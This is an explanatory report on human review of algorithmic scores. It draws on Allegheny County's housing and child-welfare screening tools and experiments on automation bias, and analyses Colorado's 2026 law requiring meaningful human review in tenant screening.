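The old interview had given white clients higher scores on average. The AHA removed that difference and, if anything, scored Black clients slightly higher, yet white clients were still more likely to be served. Most of the remaining gap involves clients who answered the questionnaire. Among the others, about 20 percent of Black clients and 21 percent of white clients were served (calculated from the table).

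White clients were about twice as likely to be assessed with the questionnaire, mainly because the county knew less about them. Their data quality indicator averaged 0.82, compared with 0.91 for Black clients. Workers mostly recorded that white clients had not lived consistently in the county, had poor data or had used few services. Low use of services is not by itself one of the four required grounds, so workers may have been using their own judgment in some of these cases. A client with few records may have been living elsewhere or may have had fewer crises.

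The questionnaire led to services much more often for white clients, and its unequal use does not explain why. Cheng and colleagues suggest that eligibility partly explains this gap, since white clients were more likely to be chronically homeless or disabled, although Black clients were more likely to be veterans. Their regression only weakly supports this explanation. Among clients with the same score and data quality, Black clients had about half the odds of being served that white clients had. Adjusting for age, gender, eligibility and assessment date barely changed that estimate but made it less precise, so it was no longer statistically significant. Only about 135 Black clients answered the questionnaire, too few to determine how much of the gap eligibility explains.

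The study is also too small to rule out that the AHA improved racial equality. The racial gap appeared to close among the highest-scoring clients, but the estimate was very uncertain. The pandemic was changing the county's housing programs at the same time. The researchers had ties to the tool. Rhema Vaithianathan led its development, Alexandra Chouldechova gave feedback on its methods, and Cameron Drayton had been a part-time intern at the department. The county could comment on the manuscript but could not block it.

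A leasing office that reviews some applications by hand could unintentionally produce the same pattern. If staff ask for extra documents only when a credit file is thin, other applicants don't get the same chance to explain themselves. The county at least required a reason each time, which let researchers see who got the second assessment and why.

### A score that missed half the problem

In August 2025 the county began basing half of the AHA score on the chance that the client will use a shelter or have contact with a street outreach team within a year. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) explains that the previous version "was not effectively prioritizing people who were at highest risk of homelessness."

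The department measures accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who later had the outcome than to one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For future homelessness, the previous version had an AUC of 0.54 and the new one has 0.68. Closer agreement with a score is an improvement only to the extent that the score measures the right thing. The score that workers had to follow from 2020 to 2025 barely predicted whether a client would remain homeless, though it predicted jail and hospital stays better.

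The update may have made the questionnaire a poorer substitute. The questionnaire predicts the original three outcomes fairly well, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.78, but its AUC for homelessness is only 0.55. That matters especially for single adults, who usually need a 10 to get housing, while families usually need at least a 7. No published study has compared the two routes by race since the change. The department expects the racial mix of top-scoring clients to stay about the same, but it expects the share of men among single adults with a 10 to rise from 68 to 77 percent.

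### Wrong scores at the child-welfare hotline

The county's other tool allows a direct test of whether workers follow wrong scores. When somebody calls the hotline about a child, staff decide whether to send an investigator. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, including sexual abuse, but leaves many others to the county's discretion. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each call from 1 to 20 using county records. The original score reflected the chance that a court would place a child outside the home, or that someone would report the child again. If the placement score was 18 or higher, the software labeled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

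Then a software fault made some database queries return zeros in place of records, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and found that most of the displayed scores were right or nearly so, but some were far off. The fault allowed a test that researchers could not ethically have set up, because they would have had to show staff wrong scores in real cases of suspected abuse.

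Suppose staff see a score of 13 for two families. The score is correct for one family, but the other should have scored 18 because the software missed several records. Staff who only follow the displayed score will investigate both kinds of family equally often, while staff who use other evidence will more often investigate families whose scores are too low.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent an investigator in almost 60 percent of the cases where the score was too low, compared with around 30 percent of the other cases. They caught even large errors. Among families who should have had the "mandatory" label, staff investigated about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared correctly.

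The investigators' later decisions suggest that the staff were right to worry. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but too low, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15 percent of the other families they visited in that range. The investigators never saw the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the calls that the software labeled mandatory, and 57 percent of those it labeled mandatory by mistake. The rate for correct labels must have been somewhat higher than 66 percent, because that figure includes the mistaken ones. Staff therefore distinguished to some extent between correct and mistaken labels, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a mistaken one. For displayed scores below the top range, De-Arteaga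 and colleagues found no comparable sign that staff corrected scores that were too high.

Not all of those investigations were mistakes, since the caller may have described something alarming that no score could include. As a rough comparison, Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that staff investigated 47 percent of calls with high scores but no mandatory label. If the wrongly labeled families were otherwise similar to the families in those calls, the label led to about ten additional investigations per hundred families, and to more if they were actually lower-risk.

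This weaker result matters most to rental applicants. A wrong recommendation to decline is also an overestimate of risk, and an employee who follows it may feel that she is being careful, since caution favors a denial in a leasing office just as it favors an investigation at the hotline. The hotline's strongest evidence concerns cases where the software failed to give a warning. For a landlord, the equivalent is noticing a problem with an applicant whom the software recommended accepting.

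The test also cannot show that staff knew a score was wrong, because they may have formed their own view of the family and given the score little weight. Either way, they avoided many of the software's mistakes. They did not ignore the score altogether, since after the tool arrived they investigated 71 percent of the families who should have had a mandatory label, up from 58 percent, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent.

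### What the hotline had that leasing offices often lack

Hotline staff could open the same county records that the software used, so when a faulty query turned a family's history into zeros, they could still look up the actual history. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the result. WinnResidential's on-site manager could not see Mikhail Arroyo's criminal record. The landlords in So's study could see applicants' records, but that alone did little to help applicants with eviction filings.

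The staff also knew how to use the records. Many had made these decisions before the county had a score, so they had practice judging a family's history themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The same doubt applies to leasing agents who have never worked without screening software. An agent might need training in reading court dockets and practice on files without a recommendation before she can be expected to notice a wrong one.

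The order of work may have helped as well. In an early staff survey, more than 60 percent of respondents said they rarely or never searched further when the score was high. That sounds like complacency, but many explained that they had already searched the records earlier in the process, or that the score already included the same information. The percentages suggest that only about 18 people answered the follow-up survey. (Experiments have tested whether seeing the evidence before the recommendation reduces deference.)

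Hotline workers probably also have more time than leasing staff. A call usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to Allegheny County DHS. There is no comparable published figure for how long leasing staff spend on a flagged application, though WinnResidential's manager announced her decision the same day she ran the check.

Accounts differ on who at the hotline had the authority to depart from a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the call workers decide, subject to a supervisor's approval for mandatory cases. The county says supervisors make all the decisions after considering the worker's recommendation. If the county is right, the results come from a team in which a second person reviewed the call before anybody acted. A leasing agent working alone might do worse with the same records and training.

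Hotline staff could override the algorithm and often did. Over the life of the first version, they declined to investigate 39 percent of calls with a mandatory label. The county allowed these overrides, though it documented and reviewed them. Staff also had no apartments to fill or leasing commissions to earn. Their employer's stated aim was to make better decisions about children, whereas a leasing company may value speed and consistency above making the right decision about each applicant.

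The hotline's software displayed only a score, with no explanation or list of the records behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that such a list might have exposed the fault, because staff would have seen the zeros. It might also have persuaded staff that they no longer needed to open the original records. Housing providers face the same uncertainty when a screening report summarizes a court case, because the summary can discourage staff from reading the docket.

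### Changes since the hotline study

The tool has changed considerably since the hotline study ended in December 2017. A second version, introduced in late 2018, no longer predicted new reports. As of 2024, staff no longer saw a number for many of the clearest cases. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes a "high-risk protocol" for scores of 18 to 20 when the household includes a child under 16, and a "low-risk protocol" for scores of 1 to 12 when all the children are at least seven. The software fills in the matching decision by default. Supervisors can change it and, according to the department, regularly do.

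This design is closer to an accept or decline recommendation than the one De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. A supervisor who disagrees now has to override the software's default, and both low and high scores can produce a default. Staff might therefore catch fewer errors. None of the later evaluations in the county's review repeated the test with wrong scores. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as still in use.

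The later evaluations mostly address racial disparities. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk calls. In a randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, the gap in investigations fell by half. These results are a serious argument against assuming that unaided human judgment is fairer. But they measure the combined effect of the software, staff and policies, so they cannot show how well staff would handle a faulty score.

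The county's review is generally favorable to its own tool, but it also includes some evidence that hotline staff did not always feel free to disagree with the score. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed hotline staff for a 2022 study. Some said they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They did not know which information the score used, and some felt that managers discounted their feedback. The study also found that staff used the details of the allegations to decide when to rely on the score.

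The county has since added software to its housing tool that checks each day's AHA scores and the data behind them for unusual changes, and holds back suspicious scores until a person has checked them. This could catch a fault that turns thousands of records into zeros. One wrong record hardly changes the overall pattern, so the software would be much less likely to catch a single client's missing hospital stay or one tenant's eviction case with the wrong outcome, and somebody still has to read the file to find those errors.

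## Experiments on what helps reviewers catch a wrong recommendation

Hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, but they had full records, experience and time, so we can't tell from their results which of these helped. Experiments can vary one condition at a time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported an early one in *Does automation bias decision-making?* In it, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with a computer that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the computer could be wrong but their gauges and map never were. Skitka gives the averages in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Students with the computer missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the computer also followed 3.92 of six false instructions,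 although the gauges or the map contradicted every one (commission errors). Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the computer was usually right.

### Professionals who overruled the software at their own expense

Choosing between applicants resembles leasing much more than flying a simulated aircraft does. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on this kind of choice for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. More than half of the participants often used decision software at work.

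The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict how well each applicant would do. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

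Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals had no software, about a third had the fair version and the rest had the generic one. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, such as two minus signs beside "Female", and an overall grade. The researchers told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

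The professionals chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55 percent of the time, even when the two overall grades were far apart. Choosing at random would have produced 50 percent. The professionals followed the generic version as often as the fair one.

Even so, the generic version affected whom they chose. Professionals without software favored women, those with the fair version favored neither gender, and those with the generic version favored men and also chose fewer Italians. However, the fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), found that the gender grades had only a marginal influence and that the shift against women appeared mainly among male professionals. The effect on Italians was clearer.

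The researchers concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard useful advice from software, rather than automation bias. The software's bias still spread, because the recommendations changed few decisions but shifted those toward the applicants the software favored. A high override rate therefore doesn't protect against a biased score, since reviewers may be overriding the wrong recommendations.

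The overrides also cost the professionals money, as the averages in the fuller report show.

| | No software | Fair version | Generic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: sums solved by the applicant the professional chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the applicant the software preferred | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: repaid on a loan of 100, applicant the professional chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
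| Lending: repaid on a loan of 100, applicant the software preferred | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The professionals chose applicants no better than chance, with or without software. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this lack of improvement as the usual finding, citing a 2021 literature review by Hemmer and colleagues. Recommendations often fail to improve people's decisions, and people would do better to follow them every time.

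This is serious evidence against broad discretion, though the experiment probably exaggerates the harm from overriding. The researchers trained the software on the same 528 applicants whom the professionals later judged and did not test it on a separate group, so it may have predicted these applicants better than it would have predicted new ones. The stakes were also small, since the largest gap in the table was worth less than one euro to a professional.

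The generic version predicted performance better than the fair one, so the professionals would have earned the most by following the discriminatory advice. A landlord could face the same conflict with a score that predicts missed rent fairly well but treats one group unlawfully, and an employee who thinks only about the company's income would have no reason to object to it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

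The professionals also had little insight into their own behavior. Those who said they relied on the software were no more likely than the others to have followed its recommendations, and users of the two versions rated them equally fair. This is a reason to doubt surveys that ask landlords how they use a score.

### A bias that no single file reveals

People followed recommendations far more often in an experiment at the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen resumes for 16 occupations. Each participant saw five candidates for a job and chose three to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to hide the study's purpose (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

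The four qualified candidates had equal credentials. Anyone who left out the unqualified man had to take both qualified candidates from one group and one from the other. Someone choosing at random among the four would have favored each group half the time.

Participants did four rounds. The first had no recommendations, and the other three had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. The researchers simulated the recommendations so they could control the bias, which they based on their 2024 study of three common AI systems. Participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. They followed the bias when it was moderate, and when it was severe they chose the software's preferred candidates about 90 percent of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

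The design helps explain why agreement was much higher than in Europe. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in age, education and income, and many had firm preferences about these. The American participants had to turn down one of four equally good candidates, so a recommendation was a convenient way to break the tie.

These were not commission errors, because nothing in any candidate's resume contradicted the recommendation. The bias was visible only across many decisions. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a human in the loop does not deal with this problem. That is right for this kind of bias, since a leasing agent who opens one file cannot tell that a score ranks Black applicants slightly lower than white applicants with the same finances. Someone at the provider or the screening company has to compare the results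 for many applicants. But the experiment did not test whether people notice a wrong recommendation when the file contains evidence against it, such as a court order dismissing an eviction case.

Distrust did not reliably protect participants either. Wilson and colleagues found that even people who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant could still be swayed by them in some circumstances. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated the computer's accuracy, believing that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when 94 percent were, yet they still followed most of the false ones.

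### Recruiters who tried less hard with better software

Reviewers may also stop checking because the software is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua models this mathematically and tests the model on 181 professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter can check a candidate properly, which takes effort but always gives the right answer, or rely on the software. She checks only when her chance of being wrong without checking outweighs the effort. As the software improves, fewer candidates are worth checking. The table below applies Dell'Acqua's formulas to a case where half the candidates are good and the effort of checking equals a tenth of the value of a correct decision.

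| Accuracy of the software alone | Files the recruiter decides without checking | Wrong decisions, as a share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 88% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 94% | 80% | 1.1% |

In Dell'Acqua's model, better software at first leads to more wrong decisions because the recruiter checks much less. Beyond a certain point, the software makes so few mistakes that wrong decisions become less common again. The recruiter checks less because she is making a reasonable trade between effort and accuracy, not because she is biased, and she still makes far fewer mistakes than the software would alone. The model assumes that checking never fails. Dell'Acqua notes that if people make mistakes even when they try, very good software will beat an unaided person.

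Each recruiter in the experiment reviewed 44 resumes for a software engineering job and judged the candidates solely on mathematical ability. The resumes came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were correct. He randomly assigned each recruiter to receive perfect, high-quality or lower-quality recommendations, or none, and told them which kind they had.

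Recruiters with the higher-quality software judged candidates less accurately than those with the lower-quality software, who spent more time on the resumes, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and improved as they went along. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference. They could improve on mediocre advice, but with higher-quality software they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, and when the recommendations were perfect, any departure from them was a mistake.

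Ethan Mollick states Dell'Acqua's result more strongly in a book quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. He writes that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with poor AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's abstract compares only the higher-quality and lower-quality versions.

Dell'Acqua suggests that an employer may get better decisions by choosing weaker software. That would be bad advice for a landlord, because weaker software makes more errors, and applicants whose files nobody checked would suffer from them. A better conclusion is that a provider should check more deliberately as its software improves, because its staff will see fewer errors and expect them less.

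### Training that explains the bias

A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report compared several remedies directly. The 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, used the same flight simulator, and the computer again gave six false instructions and missed six events.

The students received one of three kinds of training. The first group learned that they could check the computer's instructions against the gauges and the map. The second learned that they must check every instruction. The third also had to check every instruction, and learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid both.

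Students who learned that they could check followed 3.84 of the six false instructions on average, or 64 percent. Those who learned that they must check followed 3.31, but this difference could be due to chance. Those who learned about the bias followed 2.59, or 43 percent.

Bias training is therefore the remedy with the best direct evidence of reducing commission errors, and it required only spoken instructions before the flight. But trained students still followed more than two in five false instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Skitka reports that bias training worked significantly better than the plain order to check. Her published averages and standard deviations only weakly support that comparison, since a rough calculation suggests that a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. She does not report how often trained students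 rejected correct instructions, which is the most likely drawback of the training.

None of the training reduced omission errors. This makes sense, because nothing prompts a student to check when the computer gives no instruction. In a leasing office, similar training might help applicants whom the software wrongly recommends declining, without helping the landlord notice problems with applicants it recommends accepting.

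For half the students, the researchers added the word "Verify" to every instruction. This had no detectable effect on how carefully they checked, even though checking took only a glance at a gauge. CoreLogic's report on Mikhail Arroyo carried a similar request, and this result suggests that a landlord or a court should give such a line little weight as a safeguard.

Alberdi (2009), a review of research on automation bias, argues that the word "over-reliance" may lead employers to the wrong remedy, because training and new procedures do not address every cause of the behavior.

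### Explanations and stated reliability

There is only weak evidence that explaining a recommendation helps reviewers catch a wrong one, although explanations are a popular remedy. The European professionals could see how the software had graded every characteristic, including gender and nationality, yet those using the generic version still chose fewer Italians. Since every recommendation came with these grades, the experiment cannot show whether professionals would have done worse without them.

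Another group of researchers reports a more direct test in *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* (The Parliament Magazine). People in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they were told how the algorithm worked and used it over several rounds.

Explanations like these show the reviewer how the software reached its result, but not whether its information was correct. "Eviction record: minus two" may describe the score accurately but omit that a judge dismissed the case. An explanation that includes the court and case number would be more useful, because the reviewer could then look up the outcome.

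Language models add another difficulty for reviewers because they can write a fluent reason for any recommendation. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) raises the concern that these reasons may be biased and may influence the reader. The paper also cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were skeptical of AI sometimes accepted its recommendations when they were inconsistent.

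Telling reviewers how reliable the software is has had mixed results. Skitka's students knew that the computer could be wrong and the gauges could not, but knowing this did not prevent most of their commission errors. The European researchers' warning about discrimination did not make professionals less likely to follow the generic version. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked harder when they knew they had the lower-quality software.

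The difference may depend on how well the warning helps reviewers judge how much effort to put into checking. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could expect frequent mistakes, while Skitka's students knew only that some were possible. None of these experiments tested warnings about particular cases, such as "this record matches the applicant's name but not her date of birth". Such a warning would show an agent which file to check and what to look for, so it is more promising than a general statement that scores are imperfect. But it could do harm if the software attached it to so many files that staff stopped reading it.

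### Accountability and a second reviewer

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether making airline pilots answer for their decisions improved their performance in simulated flights. Imposing this accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

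Similarly, students in Skitka's study who agreed more strongly that the computer had let them offload responsibility tended to follow more false instructions. The correlation was large (0.66 among 39 students), but it does not show that giving them more responsibility would have helped.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared. This is a problem for landlords who rely on written reasons, because an agent might sincerely write that she had checked the court record when she had only seen the recommendation. A log of which documents she opened, or a copy of the record attached to her decision, would be better evidence than her memory.

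In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeat this conclusion in the published version of the study. But the second student in each pair also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the first student could press the buttons. With 48 pairs and 48 students working alone, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, such as half an error fewer out of six.

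The result is still a useful warning, because many workplaces organize second reviews similarly. A regional manager who approves denials in batches between other tasks, and sees the recommendation and the agent's decision first, spends time on the review but adds only a signature. She might do better if she read the underlying documents first or had to reach her own decision, but this experiment tested neither.

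### Judging the file before seeing the score

An agent who reads the documents and writes down her view before seeing the score has something to compare it with. None of the hiring experiments tested this remedy properly. The University of Washington participants first made a round of decisions without recommendations and treated the groups equally. They still followed the biased recommendations in later rounds. Practice on other candidates evidently did not protect them, but they had no chance to judge the same candidates before seeing the recommendations.

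The European researchers asked the professionals beforehand which characteristics they preferred in an applicant. This might have made the professionals rely less on the software, but there is no way to tell, because the researchers asked everyone.

The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes. An agent has to read every file, including the many that nobody would have questioned, which removes much of the saving the landlord bought the software for. Using the procedure only for files that the software recommended declining would take less time, but staff would soon realize that every file they judged first was a likely denial. The provider could hide this by mixing in some files that the software recommended accepting.

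Judging first could also make decisions worse. The professionals in Gaudeul's study lost money by acting on their independent views, because the applicants they favored performed no better than average. Judging first is safer when the agent answers a factual question, such as whether the court entered a judgment against the applicant, than when she forms a general impression.

### What should carry over to a leasing office

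None of these experiments involved leasing staff, and no single study covers all the conditions of their work. But some of the results depend on features that leasing offices also have.

Workload probably makes the problem worse than it was in the laboratory. Skitka's students had to keep a moving target centered while they watched the gauges, but checking took only a glance. A leasing agent may have to find a court's website, search for a case and interpret the docket while another applicant waits. In Dell'Acqua's model, if the software alone is right 88 percent of the time, doubling the effort of checking from the level in the table above raises the share of files decided without checking from 59 to 74 percent. The share of all files decided wrongly rises from 1.6 to 3.7 percent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show why putting the court record beside the recommendation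 may achieve more than urging staff to be careful. Easier access would still not help staff who misread the record, as some landlords in So's experiment may have done.

Bias training should carry over to leasing in part, because it concerns a common human tendency and requires no skill in flying. But Skitka measured its effect immediately afterward, so her experiment doesn't show whether it would last until an agent met her first wrong recommendation, perhaps months later. An office with high turnover would also have to repeat the training often, and many of its staff would lack the experience that helped Dell'Acqua's recruiters improve on mediocre advice.

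The European professionals were educated, mostly experienced and given a small financial incentive, yet their overrides did not improve their choices. Leasing staff who are free to override scores on general impressions would probably do no better. This does not weaken the case for overriding a recommendation that a document contradicts, because the professionals had no such evidence.

Feedback is the hardest condition to reproduce in leasing. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with weaker software improved over 44 resumes, but participants in the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine did not learn to reject poor advice over several rounds. The European professionals complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the software's. Leasing staff get almost no feedback on the applicants they reject, so an agent could wrongly decline people for years and stay confident in her judgment.

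A housing provider can supply some of the missing feedback by giving staff test cases with a known error. For example, it could take a closed file in which the court dismissed the eviction case, remove the applicant's name, attach a recommendation to decline, and see whether the agent catches the mistake. The agent would learn the answer the same day, and no applicant would lose an apartment. The provider should also include correct recommendations so that staff can't pass by rejecting everything the software proposes. It should mix the test cases into ordinary work, because people who know they are being tested are likely to check more carefully than usual.

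## How Colorado, California, the United Kingdom and the European Union define human review

Reviewers in Allegheny County caught wrong scores partly because they could open the records and had the authority to disagree. Colorado has now written conditions like these into law. From January 1, 2027, if a landlord turns down a renter with the help of a risk score, the renter can ask a trained person to look at the evidence and reconsider. In California, the United Kingdom and the European Union, by contrast, applicants lose the protections of the rules on automated decisions if a person takes enough part in the decision.

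One example can illustrate all four definitions. The manager of a 300-unit complex opens an application and sees a risk score and the word "decline". She has the authority to accept the applicant anyway, and she could open the court records with a few clicks. She spends a minute on the page and confirms the denial without opening the records, which show that a judge dismissed the eviction case the score was based on.

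### The five conditions in Colorado

Colorado's law replaced a broader AI law from 2024 that never took effect. Its sponsors introduced the bill on May 1, 2026, and the governor signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the company that makes the decision designates a reviewer, and the review is "meaningful" only if that person meets five conditions:

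- She has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision.
- She considers relevant, available primary evidence.
- She has training in how to conduct the review.
- She does not default to the system's output.
- She has enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

The authority requirement would disqualify many leasing staff. WinnResidential's on-site manager lacked that authority, as did the employees in Virginia whose software blocked rejected applicants. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that an October 2026 draft of the state's implementing rules would also require protecting reviewers from steering and retaliation. The draft would let reviewers work for an outside company, but only if the contract kept the landlord from influencing individual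 reviews.

The Act does not define "primary evidence". In a leasing office it presumably means the court docket or the pay stubs, not the screening company's summary of them. The word "available" could weaken the condition, because a housing provider that hides records from its staff, as WinnResidential did, might argue that they were not available to the reviewer. The text doesn't rule out that reading, though it would defeat the condition's purpose, since the provider itself can open the records.

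The Act also doesn't specify what the training must contain. The content could matter a great deal, since only training about the bias itself clearly reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment. A landlord could satisfy the statute's wording with an hour of training on how to use the software. The October draft would also have required an appropriate understanding of the subject. For eviction records, that should include knowing what a dismissal is.

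The ban on defaulting to the output comes closest to a legal rule against automation bias, but compliance with it is the hardest of the five requirements to prove. A reviewer who confirms a denial may have defaulted, or she may have read everything and agreed. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at the state's October hearing asked whether a review should count because of its independence and quality or because the reviewer changed the outcome. Quality is the better standard, because the European professionals often overrode their software without choosing better applicants. A log of the documents the reviewer opened would be better evidence of quality than an override rate.

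The reviewer depends on the screening company for the last condition. The Act requires developers, the companies that sell the software, to give landlords a statement of its intended and inappropriate uses, its known limitations and the categories of its training data, along with instructions for human review. Developers do not have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets. A reviewer should therefore be able to learn that an eviction filing was a principal reason for a low score, but perhaps not how many points the filing took off.

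The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) limited this protection for trade secrets somewhat. A company that withheld a trade secret would still have had to supply enough information in another form to comply with the statute. A landlord who could not accurately explain why the software had influenced a denial would have violated the disclosure rules, which would have made it risky to buy a score that nobody in the company could explain.

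### When a Colorado landlord has to offer a review

The Act applies to leases of homes in Colorado, even if the applicant lives in another state. The right to a review arises after an "adverse outcome" if an automated output "materially influenced" the decision. To meet that standard, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending.

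Having a person make the final decision does not remove this right. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the Act has no categorical exception for human review, and that a company would have little reason to buy a tool whose output did not affect its decisions. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reports that, under the final rules, an output may materially influence a decision if the person responsible for the decision reviews it, or if the company uses it to narrow the information that person considers.

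The October draft turned this into a presumption that an individual score or recommendation had influenced the decision-maker if she saw it and her decision matched it. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives an example from employment, in which the presumption applied to a promotion score even though the manager also interviewed every candidate and read their files. By analogy, the presumption would also apply to a leasing manager who reads the whole application and then agrees with a "decline" recommendation.

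The landlord could rebut the presumption. Relevant evidence in the draft included whether the decision-maker had consulted the output, whether she had independently analyzed substantial primary evidence, and whether the company had told staff in its materials to treat the output as authoritative. One version the attorney general's office released for comment in August mentioned a judgment recorded before the decision-maker saw the output (National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026)). Colorado may therefore allow landlords to avoid the Act through human judgment, but this route would be much narrower than California's.

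If the software recommends accepting an applicant but the manager refuses her because of a bad feeling, the presumption does not apply, because the decision does not match the output. The applicant then probably can't demand a review under this Act and would have to rely on fair housing law, even though the manager made the kind of subjective judgment that fixed criteria are supposed to prevent.

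An applicant whom the landlord accepts on worse terms can also have a right to a review, if the terms are likely to limit her access to the home. In the August draft's example, a landlord charged one tenant a $2,500 deposit for a three-bedroom apartment because software had found too little rental history in the application. Other tenants had paid as little as $1,500. This matters because landlords often accept a riskier applicant only with a deposit, as many did in So's experiment.

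The Act excludes tools that a person uses solely to organize or present information for human review, so a plain list of an applicant's court records is probably exempt. But CoreLogic's "Record(s) Found" result probably is not exempt, because the program sorted applicants by the landlord's criteria before anyone saw the file.

The Act also excludes technology for preventing fraud. Its examples include identity checks, monitoring, and reporting controls "required under state or federal law". If software rejects an applicant because it flags her pay stubs as fake, the landlord will likely claim this exclusion. It is unclear whether "required under state or federal law" applies to the whole list. If it does, the exclusion wouldn't cover a fraud check that the landlord chose to buy. A broad reading would leave a serious gap, because an honest applicant with an unusual pay stub needs a human reviewer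 as much as one with a dismissed eviction case.

### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

A landlord has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act does not define. The final rules list factors including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of a review, and the availability of qualified people. A company that refuses a review on this ground must support the refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

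Cost will rarely be a good reason to refuse human review in tenant screening. Checking a court record by hand costs much less than the fee an applicant typically pays. Even if a review takes half an hour of an employee's time, it costs far less than a month of lost rent. A large landlord that receives thousands of requests could have a better argument, but so many requests might also mean that its criteria are wrong.

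The October draft was more generous to renters than the statute alone. It presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision caused a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, including shelter. Many applicants who lose one apartment can rent another, as landlords would presumably point out, but someone whose eviction record appears in every report that landlords in town buy cannot.

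Under the same draft, a landlord could rebut the presumption by showing that a review could not change the outcome. This could reward the worst policies. A landlord who rejects everyone with an eviction filing, including those who won in court, could argue that a reviewer would find the filing and reject the applicant again. But a reviewer with authority to override the decision can also depart from the policy. If nobody has that authority, the landlord has failed the first condition of the definition and should not be able to use that failure as an excuse.

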